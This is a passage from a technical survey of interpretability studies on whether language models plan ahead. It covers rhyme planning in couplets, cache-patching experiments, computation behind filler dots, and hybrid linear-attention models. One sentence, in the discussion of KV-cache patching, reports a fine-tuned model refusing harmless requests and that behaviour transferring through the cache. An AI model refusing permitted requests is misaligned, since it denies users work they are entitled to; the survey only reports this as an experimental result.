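| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

These numbers come from only five pairs of first lines, and results varied a lot between pairs, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large for that to explain. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B and doesn't use the line break, while Gemma 2 9B has a third as many and does.

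Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B also encode the rhyme at the line break, where a probe predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. But replacing the vector at the line break had almost no effect, so later tokens apparently don't use this information.

### Into the line break and out again

In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word's vector in a single layer worked well in the lower layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the line break's vector began to work at about the same depth, and the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. Changing a vector at one layer affects only the cache entries in higher layers, so most of the rhyme information has already moved from the last word to the line break by about layer 30.

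Ma and Rui used attention weights to look for the heads that move the rhyme information. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 put 95 to 99% of their attention on the last word. Replacing the outputs of just those three had almost no effect. In the path-patching experiment with "fright" and "fear", replacing five heads together produced the donor's rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer.

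Replacing the perceptron outputs at the line break never produced the donor's rhyme. This suggests that later tokens mostly use a copy of the first line's rhyme stored at the line break, not a new word that the perceptrons computed there.

Maar and colleagues studied the other half of the route, from the line break to the second line, in Gemma 2 9B. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered toward "-ain" at the line break, "enduring sun and rain" became the more likely ending.

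The two versions first differ after "enduring", where the model continues with either "every" or "sun". Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads at that position with their outputs from the steered run. For this couplet and three others, the table shows the score of the steered continuation's first token minus that of the unsteered continuation's first token.

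| Unsteered ending | Steered ending | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" | "sun and rain" | -2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "in vain" | "quite sick" | -3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | -14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | -4.94 | -1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

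Head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 were together enough to make the model prefer the steered continuation in three of the four couplets. Both attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break.

Perceptrons in layers 30 to 39 turn the heads' output into predictions for specific words, such as "sun", and replacing the perceptrons' outputs recovered nearly the whole effect. The information goes from the line break at layer 27, where Maar and colleagues added the steering vector, through heads in layers 30 and 31, to these perceptrons. The researchers had picked positions where steering made a large difference, so the four couplets don't show how much these heads matter elsewhere.

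In their attention knockout of Gemma 3 27B, the model could still rhyme well with either position blocked, but not with both.

They also measured whether the earlier words in the second line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the remaining words favor the rhyme, the model should often produce it without seeing the first line. It did so most often for lines written with no attention blocked, so both positions seem to help the model choose the words before the rhyme.

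The knockout results make the most sense if the block applied only while the model was writing the second line. If it had also applied at the line break, the line break couldn't have copied the rhyme directly from the last word, and blocking the last word alone should have done much more damage.

The last word may be a backup source for the rhyme, which would reconcile the knockout with Ma and Rui's results. They describe a handoff in which the line break replaces the last word as the source of the rhyme, whereas the knockout shows that the model can do without the line break. When the line break is blocked, the heads can still read the sound at the last word. When an experimenter instead puts a different rhyme at the line break, the two positions hold conflicting rhymes, and the model uses the one at the line break 67% of the time. The exceptions fit the suggestion by Maar and colleagues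 that some information passes directly from the last word to later tokens.

### Looking back near the end of the line in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they used transcoders and attribution graphs. They found that the larger models show little sign of planning at the start of the second line and retrieve the rhyme later.

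The main example begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen3-14B continues with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, one set of active features marks the end of a line of poetry and another represents the sound "-ayed". About halfway through the second line, a third set becomes active, which signals that the end of this line is approaching. These near-end features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring the "-ayed" features forward. The sound features then stay active in the second line until the model writes "laid".

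Their graphs also hold attention weights fixed, so they couldn't show that the near-end features direct the heads. Hanna and Ameisen tested this separately, on couplets that each model had rhymed correctly:

- When they amplified the near-end features early in the second line, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens sooner. Sometimes they rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
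- When they suppressed the near-end features throughout the second line, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time, though the lines stayed fluent.
- Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line also brought rhyming below 20%, apparently because the heads could no longer find the right position.

They then picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line had dropped most when they suppressed the near-end features. They redirected that attention to the first token of the text and changed nothing else. Rhyming accuracy again fell far below its original 100%, but it was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. The rhyme depends on these heads, but other heads probably retrieve it too.

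In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second line, whereas the heads in Qwen3 do so near the end of the second line. The later layers of Gemma 2 9B usually make little use of this information until near the end of the line, where the rhyme begins to limit which words will fit.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was already using the planned word by the time it wrote "like", the fourth of the line's seven words. Because the graphs of Claude take the attention weights as given, they don't show when its heads start attending to the line break.

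In Qwen3, an attention head may retrieve the rhyme sound several words before the model produces the rhyming word, so a knockout that covers only the last position could miss this retrieval.

Hanna and Ameisen also swapped the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those for another sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this result as forward planning.

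The evidence for backward planning was weak. In the larger models, steering changed the wording of the second line more than random sampling did, but the new words barely made the new rhyme more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering and gave the models the altered line without its last word, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

Maar and colleagues, however, found that in all 23 of their models, including the Qwen3 ones, the words of the second line favored the right rhyme more than chance would predict. Both results may be correct, because Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing the second, while Hanna and Ameisen left it in place. If a model can still look up a rhyme in the first line, a slight hint from the second line's words may make no visible difference.

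### Models that seem to choose the rhyme at the end

Some models appear to improvise, as the Anthropic researchers had expected Claude to do. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma 2 2B, tested on the same carrot couplet, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which ends in Claude's other candidate word.

The test counts a feature as planning if it raises the score of a later word, and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. No feature met these conditions at any point in the line. The circuit for "habit" contained one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that raised the score of "habit" mattered only at the final step, where the sound and the theme combined.

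The same model does plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma, a feature for the digit "1" was already active, eight tokens before the model would write that digit. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket and leave out the sorting rule.

Jacopin tested whether the same model's base version stores a rhyme at the line break, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the vector after that line, at every layer, with the one from the other poem and let the model write the fourth line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a switching rate of 1.4%.

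The two poems' vectors at the line break differed, so that position recorded something about the last word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

In a related test, Jacopin injected the word "around" at the line break, much as Lindsey and colleagues had injected "green". The model began its line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme. The injection strongly affected the next token but not the rhyme word. A researcher who checked only whether the injection had some effect would have counted it as a success.

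Jacopin thinks the simplest explanation is that the model chooses the rhyme at the end of the line, but doesn't claim to have shown this, because the evidence is a null result at the line break. That result also fits a model that reads the rhyme from the last word and uses it throughout the line. The test on the carrot couplet looks for features that represent a specific later word, so it could also miss a stored rhyme sound that shaped the whole line.

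### A stored sound or a stored word

In Claude, the line break holds the word "rabbit". In the Gemma models, it seems to hold mainly a sound.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B toward a particular rhyme word, such as "light" rather than "night". These words rhyme, so a model that stores only the sound cannot distinguish them at the line break. They built steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and applied them after a line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families could achieve. These results may still overstate how much the models store a particular word, because the vectors came from a handful of prompts and may also have carried the prompts' topics.

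A feature in Gemma 2 9B provides similar evidence. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after such a word when it ends the first line of a couplet, but not the second, after which no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not on the line break, which is consistent with the failure of line-break steering in Llama models.

Qwen3 also mostly stores the sound, often with separate features for a vowel and a final consonant. But in a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features in the second line for a specific upcoming word, such as a "night" feature that became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified such features in the middle of simple stories, Qwen3-14B sometimes adapted the phrase to fit the word, turning "She saw a cat" into "She saw a cat in the night". Only about 10% of its outputs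 contained the word, made sense and led up to the word properly.

These results allow for a case between choosing "rabbit" at the line break and looking for a rhyme at "starving", in which a model stores the sound early and chooses the word partway through the line. In the steered version of the brick couplet, Gemma 2 9B could read only the injected "-ain" sound from the line break and not choose "rain" until "enduring", where it has to decide between "every" and "sun". Choosing "sun" would still be backward planning, but the model would have chosen "rain" only three words before writing it.

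### When reading the last word is evidence of a plan

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) asked Llama 3.2 1B for words that rhyme with a given word. This is an example of reading a rhyme without planning, because the rhyme was the next token.

Much of the information needed to rhyme is already in the embeddings. A linear probe trained on them identified the sounds in about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for random embeddings. When McLaughlin and colleagues edited a word's embedding by subtracting the direction for the vowel in "leet" and adding the direction for the one in "let", the model's rhymes tended to switch to the new vowel.

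To find out how the sound reaches the answer, they ran the model on pairs of words such as "clean" and "track" and swapped the outputs of individual components. One attention head in layer 12 had the largest effect, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next strongest component reached 0.19. At the last token of the prompt, this head attends to the word to rhyme with and adds information about its sound.

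Two other heads have nearly the same attention pattern. When McLaughlin and colleagues removed all three, the model wrote rhymes in pieces, such as "l" followed by "ush" for "plush", instead of as single tokens. With any one of the three left in place, the model behaved normally. As with the heads that copy "Mary", removing one head at a time would have underestimated their importance.

A model writing a couplet could look up the sound of the first line's last word only when it reaches the end of the second line, with no earlier preparation. Steering at that word in a low layer would still change the rhyme, because it has much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The success of last-word steering in 23 models therefore shows that later tokens get the rhyme from that position, but not that the models had planned anything by the end of the first line.

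Defining a plan as a representation that exists before a word and later causes it is too broad here. The model represents the sound of "fright" before "night" appears, and this helps cause "night", but the sound is simply a property of the prompt. A plan should contain something that "fright" doesn't determine, or at least influence what the model writes before the rhyme.

Rhyme information at the line break is better evidence, because the model had to put it there. But if Gemma 3 27B only copies the sound from one position to the next, the line break is a relay position, and the model may not have chosen a word yet. The switch from "every" to "sun" shows that Gemma 2 9B uses the coming rhyme to choose earlier words, though it could do this by looking up the sound when it needs it.

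When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model still rhymed but ended on "habit" instead. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the sound of the first line alone can't explain the choice between them. The suppression removed a preference for one rhyming word over another, and later tokens had depended on that preference.

Both versions of that line begin with "His hunger was", then one continues with "like" and the other with "a". The visible text is identical up to that point, so only attention can have carried the difference from the line break. It is less clear how much the last word depended on the line break, because "a powerful" already suggests "habit", and the model may have relied partly on the words it had just written.

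## Replacing cache entries while the visible text stays the same

Once an edited run and the original run have produced different words, those words can cause later differences too. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the visible text the same up to the output of interest, so that only the cache can carry a difference.

Let $S_t$ be the cache after $t$ tokens, $w_{t+1}$ the token that the model processes next, and $G$ the function that turns these into probabilities for the following token. For two runs $A$ and $B$ of the same model on the same tokens,

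$$G(S_t^{A}, w_{t+1}) \neq G(S_t^{B}, w_{t+1}) \;\Rightarrow\; S_t^{A} \neq S_t^{B}.$$

The weights are the same in both runs, so if the probabilities differ, the caches must differ too. Any edit to the model must have ended before the model processes $w_{t+1}$. The experimenter must also compare probabilities, or always take the most probable token, because random sampling can make identical runs differ. Swapping cache entries between the runs shows which entries cause the difference.

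Running a model normally twice on the same text should produce matching caches, so getting different ones requires changing something other than that text. Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the cache entries for summaries without the reasoning they summarized. Others have edited a neuron, varied the earlier text, or used a second version of the model. Rounding errors can also make the caches differ.

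### Rounding errors

A cache built one token at a time, as in decoding, should equal one built in a single pass, as in prefill. On real hardware they differ slightly, because the computer does the same arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, built both caches for a 14-billion-parameter model partway through answering 200 science questions, and had the model continue from each.

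With 16-bit numbers, the caches differed by about 1.2%, and 166 of the 200 continuations diverged, after a median of 88 identical tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the caches differed by about 0.0004%, and the two continuations in every pair were identical. Lorup also swapped whole caches in 24 cases known to diverge and in 48 others chosen without looking at the outcome, 43 of which diverged. In all 67 divergent cases, the continuation followed the cache it received, in both directions of the swap.

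The cache can therefore carry a difference past dozens of identical tokens, but this difference was a rounding error, not a plan. The model answered 93 questions correctly with one cache and 95 with the other, so the rounding errors probably changed the output only where two words were about equally likely. A divergence in this design shows that the caches differed, but not what the difference means. Experimenters also have to rule out rounding as the cause. Qasim and colleagues compared 30 tokens with and without a cache, which may have been too few for rounding to change the output.

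### A choice between 17 and 15

Huang and Liu changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15 with an edit that fits this design. Their prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Among the thirty correct answers, the model normally gives 17 a probability of 0.60 and 15 a probability of 0.40. At the last position before the number, they raised the activation of one neuron in the perceptron of layer 29 from -9.86 to -8.04, which changed the probabilities to 0.49 for 17 and 0.51 for 15.

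Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed the "1" that begins both answers. After that, the two runs had the same weights and the same text, but one continued with 7 and the other with 5.

By the depth rule, a change to the perceptron in layer 29 can affect the cache only from layer 30 onward. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 35, so the change is limited to six layers at a single position, or 12,288 numbers. Nothing else in the saved caches had changed.

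Huang and Liu measured the model's preference between the two digits after it had processed the "1":

$$m = \log P(7) - \log P(5).$$

The measured value was 0.390 nats in the normal run and -0.030 nats in the edited run, a drop of 0.420. Parts of the cache entry were then copied from one run to the other.

| What they copied | Share of the change |
|---|---|
| Keys and values in layers 30 to 35 | 100% |
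| Keys and values in layers 32 and 33 | About 68% |
| Values alone in layers 32 and 33 | About 54% |
| Keys alone in layers 32 and 33 | About 14% |

Copying all six layers also swapped the answers. Layers 30, 31, 34 and 35 contributed, but less than layers 32 and 33.

The values mattered about four times as much as the keys, which suggests that the edit changed what the heads at "1" copied more than where they attended. These two effects aren't fully separate, because changing a value in layer 32 also changes the queries in layer 33.

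To find the heads that read the entry, Huang and Liu started from the edited run and gave it the normal run's values in layers 32 and 33. Most of the resulting change came through attention in layer 33, and much of that through head 26. Copying only this head's new output into the edited run moved the preference back toward 7 by 36% of the original change, which was 82% of the effect of all the layer's heads together. The other 31 heads had a much smaller effect, but copying their outputs also brought back the answer 17, because the edited run was so close to a tie. Head 26 is therefore one of several heads that read the entry, and checking only the answer would not have distinguished it from the others.

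The cache entry may hold something less specific than the choice of 15. Huang and Liu made the same edit in 18 prompts, and in nearly all of them it shifted probability among the thirty numbers in a similar pattern. Numbers starting with 2 always became less probable relative to numbers starting with 1, as did 17 relative to 15. In the selected prompt, 17 became less probable overall but more probable relative to 23. The edit seems to have changed the model's number probabilities in a general way, which happened to put 15 ahead.

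Huang and Liu chose this case because it was the only one of the 199 conditions they had measured in which the most probable number changed. The gap between 17 and 15 was 0.39 nats in this prompt, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 prompts.

With a new wording, a slightly stronger edit lowered the preference for 7 from 10.93 to 10.57 nats, and the model still answered 17. Huang and Liu later tried twelve more wordings, but only one met their conditions, which included that the model normally answer 17. With that wording, the edit lowered the preference from 5.85 to 5.44 nats, and the answer again stayed the same. The edit still shifted the preference by roughly the same amount, but it could change the answer only when the preference was close to a tie.

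The researchers had also imposed the preference themselves. When they swapped this neuron's activation between prompts with naturally different instructions, the model's choices hardly moved toward those of the other prompt. Replacing the cache entries for a number that appeared earlier in the text had a much larger effect, with scores of 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means a complete switch. But that number was in the visible text, so the effect could have occurred without the model storing an unwritten choice.

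Finally, the edited entry is only one token before the "1". This makes the result easy to interpret, because no position between them could relay the information and the heads at "1" must read the altered entry directly. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a choice would persist across six words.

### Differences that the model produces itself

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) applies the same design without editing any neurons. A model answers a question with a document in its prompt and later reports whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The researchers paired runs with identical question and answer tokens but different documents. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other, and left the second run's document and all its other cache entries unchanged.

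Every eligible report matched the donor run, which supplied the cache entries. For example, a model given an irrelevant document reported that its answer came from the document after receiving entries from a run whose document did support the answer. Copying a run's own entries back into it, or copying in entries from another run in the same condition, never changed the report.

In one respect this is stronger evidence of a stored result than the choice between 17 and 15. The recipient's own document was still in the cache, and attending to it again would have supported the original report. The model relied on the entries at the question and answer instead, so recomputation evidently didn't determine the outcome. However, the stored information is a record of an answer the model had already written rather than a plan.

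In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) produced caches for the same prompt with two versions of a model, the original and one they had trained further on a particular behavior. They then had the original write the answer while reading the trained version's cache. If the trained version had learned to always reply in German, the original usually did so too. Refusing harmless requests also carried over, but skills such as extracting records in a fixed format or parsing sentences generally did not.

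A model can select German once, while processing the prompt, and use that stored choice when generating later tokens. A skill has to be applied at each output token, and the original version of the model lacks the weights for it. Much of the effect came from a few positions, including formatting tokens and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that the model learned during training to store the behavior at those positions.

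Only the start of such an answer cleanly tests the cache, because once the model has written a few German words, it can infer the language from the text. A general tendency to reply in German is also much broader than a stored plan to use one particular word.

### Computation behind rows of dots

Some models answer better when a row of meaningless dots comes between the question and the answer. The dots are the same whatever the question, so their text carries no information about it. If a model uses what it computed at those positions, it must read the results from the cache.

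Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with open weights. A typical question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model had to answer at once, without written reasoning. The table shows accuracy with and without filler. Counting sequences such as "1 2 3" worked about as well as dots. The figures in the table use whichever kind of filler the paper reported.

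| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact | 54% to 72% | Not reported |
| Add two facts | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Name a letter in an unstated word, such as a capital city | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

The dots helped only if they came after the question, as one would expect, because earlier dots can't attend to it. Dots add positions but no layers, so they probably help by letting the model look up different facts at different positions instead of fitting everything into one.

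The attention weights fit this account. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position put up to 15.8% of its attention on the question when there were no dots between them. With dots in between, this fell to 3 or 4%, and the dots received 13% if there were ten of them and 18% if there were a hundred. The dots put 5 to 12% of their own attention on the question in the middle layers. Much of the information apparently goes from the question to the dots, and from there to the answer.

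Brauer and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to vectors in the middle of the network to see which numbers scored highest. For the question about tungsten and carbon, the expected pattern is 74 at the first few dots, 6 at later ones, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. Correct answers generally followed this pattern. In wrong answers, the two facts were usually present but the sum was missing.

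Neither observation shows that the model uses what it stores at the dots, so Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache entries there. They took 500 pairs of questions that asked for different facts but added the same number to them. In each pair, they copied the entries for a hundred dots from one question's run (the donor) to the other's (the recipient), leaving the recipient's text unchanged. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the recipient's predictions and became the recipient's answer 13% of the time. That rate was 22% among pairs where the donor had been right and the recipient wrong.

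Rank can make an effect look larger than it is. Most of these answers are numbers below about 200, so 96th place may be roughly where an arbitrary number would rank, and an answer in 11th place can still have very little probability. But the effect is specific to the donor's answer, which general damage to the cache or a rounding error would not be expected to favor.

The equations gave a similar result. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The recipient's answer changed 35% of the time but matched the donor's only 6.4% of the time, so most changes produced a number that was correct for neither problem. Perhaps the model could still read the recipient's own question and combined parts of both computations.

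In the 500 pairs, the donor's fact and the donor's finished sum would have pushed the recipient toward the same answer, so the experiment couldn't show which of them the dots stored. Brauer and colleagues then used questions with two facts and changed only one. The 50 dots took up 53 token positions, and the changed fact was decodable at 12 of them. Replacing all 53 raised the donor's answer by 70 places, and replacing only those 12 raised it by 65. Replacing the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced the donor's answer. The model seems to store the separate facts at particular dots and read them from there.

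This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but Brauer and colleagues ran the replacements on only one model, a compressed version of DeepSeek V3. The dots also hold steps toward an answer the model has to give immediately afterward, not a word stored for use later in a sentence.

In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the dots. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, could also write them itself when told not to reason in words. When it wrote 25 dots, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%. A model can therefore benefit from what it computes while writing tokens, even if those tokens reveal nothing about the problem.

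### The animal in the next sentence

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on models' internal vectors at the end of a prompt, before the models generated any output. The probes predicted several properties of the answer better than chance, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and, for short stories, which animal would appear. Dong and colleagues took this as strong evidence that models have planned at least part of an answer by the end of the prompt.

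They also applied the animal probe at points within the story. Its accuracy was high at first, dipped in the middle, and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret the dip as weaker planning, with the model attending more to the next word. But the model may not have lost a plan, because the cache entry at the end of the prompt stays available throughout.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether later tokens use that entry. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in most layers of Llama 3 8B on a measure of accuracy that weights the four animals equally. Guessing would score about 0.25. The probe scored nearly 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B,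 but below 0.5 in the other Qwen3 models.

But when they replaced the vectors at that token in every layer, the donor's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases.

Even the 10% may overstate the effect. If the replacement only disturbed the model, and it then picked one of the other three common animals at random, about a third of the changes would match the donor by chance. With 30% of cases changing, that alone would give 10%. The replacement also forces the donor's first word, which should have made the donor's animal more likely if it had any effect. Llama 3 8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also studied, followed the donor somewhat more often than the rest.

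Hanna and Ameisen suspect that there was no plan. In one example, the model continued a story about a father and daughter polishing their car with "As they worked, a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the model need not have chosen "fox" before writing those words. The probe could still succeed if it detected the subject of the story. A story set in a garden probably makes some animals more likely than others, so a vector that represents the garden would help to predict the animal before the model had chosen one.

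Alternatively, the model could have stored the animal at several positions, as Li found for conclusions about a prompt field. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would have had to find and change all the relevant features to see a strong effect.

This possibility can be tested because every prompt has the same instruction after the story's first sentence. An experimenter could copy the donor's cache entries for the whole instruction and leave the entries for the story sentence unchanged. If the donor's animal then appeared, the model had stored it somewhere in the copied entries. If not, the choice must depend mainly on the story sentence.

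Recomputation would explain the failure equally well. The model may favor a fox at the end of the prompt, then work out the same preference again from the story when it reaches the noun. Replacing the last position would remove only the earlier result. The published test can't distinguish this from a model that never chose an animal in advance, since in both cases the model chooses from the story at the noun without using the stored information. Either seems more likely than a scattered plan, because the model can still easily read the story and the sentence puts few constraints on the choice of animal, but a test of one position can't rule out a scattered plan.

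### Comparing the three replacements

| Test | Gap before the output | Movement toward the donor | Donor's output outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Liu, number choice | One token | 100% with six layers, 68% with two | Yes in the selected prompt with all six layers; in the other prompts both runs answered 17 |
| Brauer and colleagues, dots | Up to about 100 tokens | From 96th to 11th place | 13% |
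| Hanna and Ameisen, story animal | Six words in the example with the fox | Not measured | Under 10% |

Distance doesn't explain these differences, because the dots had a donor-specific effect over a longer stretch than the story did. The measures also aren't equivalent, since a share of a change in log probability can be large even when the answer stays the same. It was large when replacing two layers' entries failed to change the answer from 17 to 15.

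The other information the model could read probably matters more. Nothing in the visible text corresponded to the edited neuron, so the model could get Huang and Liu's change only from the altered entry. With the dots and the story prompt, by contrast, the recipient's own question or story was still in the cache and pointed to another answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reports in *Context or Knowledge* followed the copied entries even though the original document was still in view.

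A couplet would fall somewhere in between. The model can read the sound of "grab it" throughout the second line, but that sound fits both "rabbit" and "habit". The runs with and without "rabbit" suppressed both start the line with "His hunger was". After those words, an experimenter could swap the two runs' cache entries for the line break and see whether "like" or "a" comes next. If swapping only the line break's entries had no effect, but also swapping the entries for "His" and "hunger" did, those words would be acting as relay positions.

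## Models in which attention is not the only carrier

In a standard decoder, an internal result reaches later positions only through attention, because no other component combines positions, and sampling passes on only a single token. In several newer designs, one of these conditions doesn't hold. Hybrid models, including some of the largest open models of 2026, have layers that carry a running state from token to token. Models that reason in latent vectors feed a whole vector back as the next input. Diffusion language models drop the causal mask and fill in many positions at once, so a later word can change the vectors at an earlier position. Li counts them among the models with no cache of per-token entries to edit.

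### A state that merges its sources

The most common running state in open models comes from Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, as ordinary attention does. It then adds the key and value to a matrix $S$ of fixed size, and doesn't keep them separately. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the rule as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

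The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old state, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token writes to it. The term with $k_t k_t^{\top}$ erases part of what the state held under the new key. The head then reads the state with its query, as $S_t^{\top} q_t$.

Suppose each key is two numbers, each value is one number, $\beta$ is always 1, and $\alpha$ is always 0.9. The state is empty when the model reaches the line break, where it writes the value 10 under the key (1, 0). It then writes the value 4 at "His" under the key (0.5, 0.87), which partly overlaps with the first key.

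| After | State | What the query (1, 0) returns |
|---|---|---|
| The line break | (10, 0) | 10 |
| "His" | (8.75, -0.43) | 8.75 |

The line break contributes 6.75 of the 8.75 and "His" contributes 2, but the state holds only the sums. The query would have returned 9, all from the line break, if the keys had been at right angles, and 4, with nothing left from the line break, if they had been identical.

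Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, describe such a state as a small linear model that learns to predict each value from its key, with one training step per token. In this view, the premise that the weights stay fixed is not quite true, because the layer trains a small set of them as it processes tokens.

Each layer updates its own earlier state, so the state can also change with every token without moving up through the layers. The information a layer adds to its state still comes from the layer below.

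### How common these layers are

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pattern in Qwen3.5 as three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Qwen's model card gives the same layout for the 397-billion-parameter version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a similar proportion for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Kimi K3's state layers use Kimi Delta Attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this method replaces the single forget gate with a separate one for each dimension of the key. Some parts of the state can therefore last much longer than others. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) reports that the November successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps these state layers and changes only the attention layers.

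The table adds figures from *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026). Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are milder hybrids because their other layers still use attention, but over a short window.

| Model | Layers | Attention over the whole text | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 16 | 48 Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60 | 15 | 45 Gated DeltaNet |
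| Ornith-1.0-397B | 60 | 15 | 45 Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 24 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 24, reading selected tokens | 69 Kimi Delta Attention |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 10 | 50 with a window of 1,024 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 18 | 18 with a window of 128 tokens |

The Qwen3 models in the couplet experiments use attention in every layer, so those results may not carry over to Qwen3.5.

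The fixed-size state in Qwen3.5-397B has ample room for a couplet. According to the dimensions on Qwen's model card, the model's 45 state layers hold about 47 million numbers, while its 15 attention layers store 15,360 numbers per token, so the cache needs 3,072 tokens to reach the size of the state. Each state head also has room for 128 keys at right angles to one another, so over six words the state could easily keep the line break's contribution separate if the model has learned suitable keys.

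### Why one position is hard to cut out

Attention knockout masks a single entry, but a running state has no entry for the line break. In the example, subtracting the original 10 from the state after "His" would make the query return -1.25, but without the line break the right answer is 2. The experimenter has to follow the write through every update since. The contribution of source $s$ to reading position $t$ is

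$$\beta_s \left( q_t^{\top} P_{s,t}\, k_s \right) v_s, \qquad P_{s,t} = \prod_{u=s+1}^{t} \alpha_u \,(I - \beta_u k_u k_u^{\top}),$$

with the latest update on the left. The number in front of $v_s$ corresponds to an attention weight, but it can be negative, and it depends on every key between the source and the reader. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring how much each input token matters, likewise has to pass backward through all the intervening updates.

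This calculation is exact within one layer. However, the line break also erased part of the older state, and the experimenter must decide whether to undo that erasure too.

A second difficulty is that many of these layers blend neighboring tokens before they write. In Mamba, a state space model, a short convolution combines each token with the three before it, so the line break's content would also enter the writes at "His", "hunger" and "was". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that when only a token's direct contribution was subtracted, the model could often still refer to that token. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, so there is no simple way to subtract the token's contribution to later writes as well.

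The standard version of Kimi Delta Attention, which also uses a convolution of width four, has the same leak. Song and Chen replaced the convolution with a small attention step over the same four tokens. In one of their models, the value written at a position drew most heavily on the previous token in 42% of cases. The value written at "His" may therefore come mostly from the line break.

### Knockout in state space models

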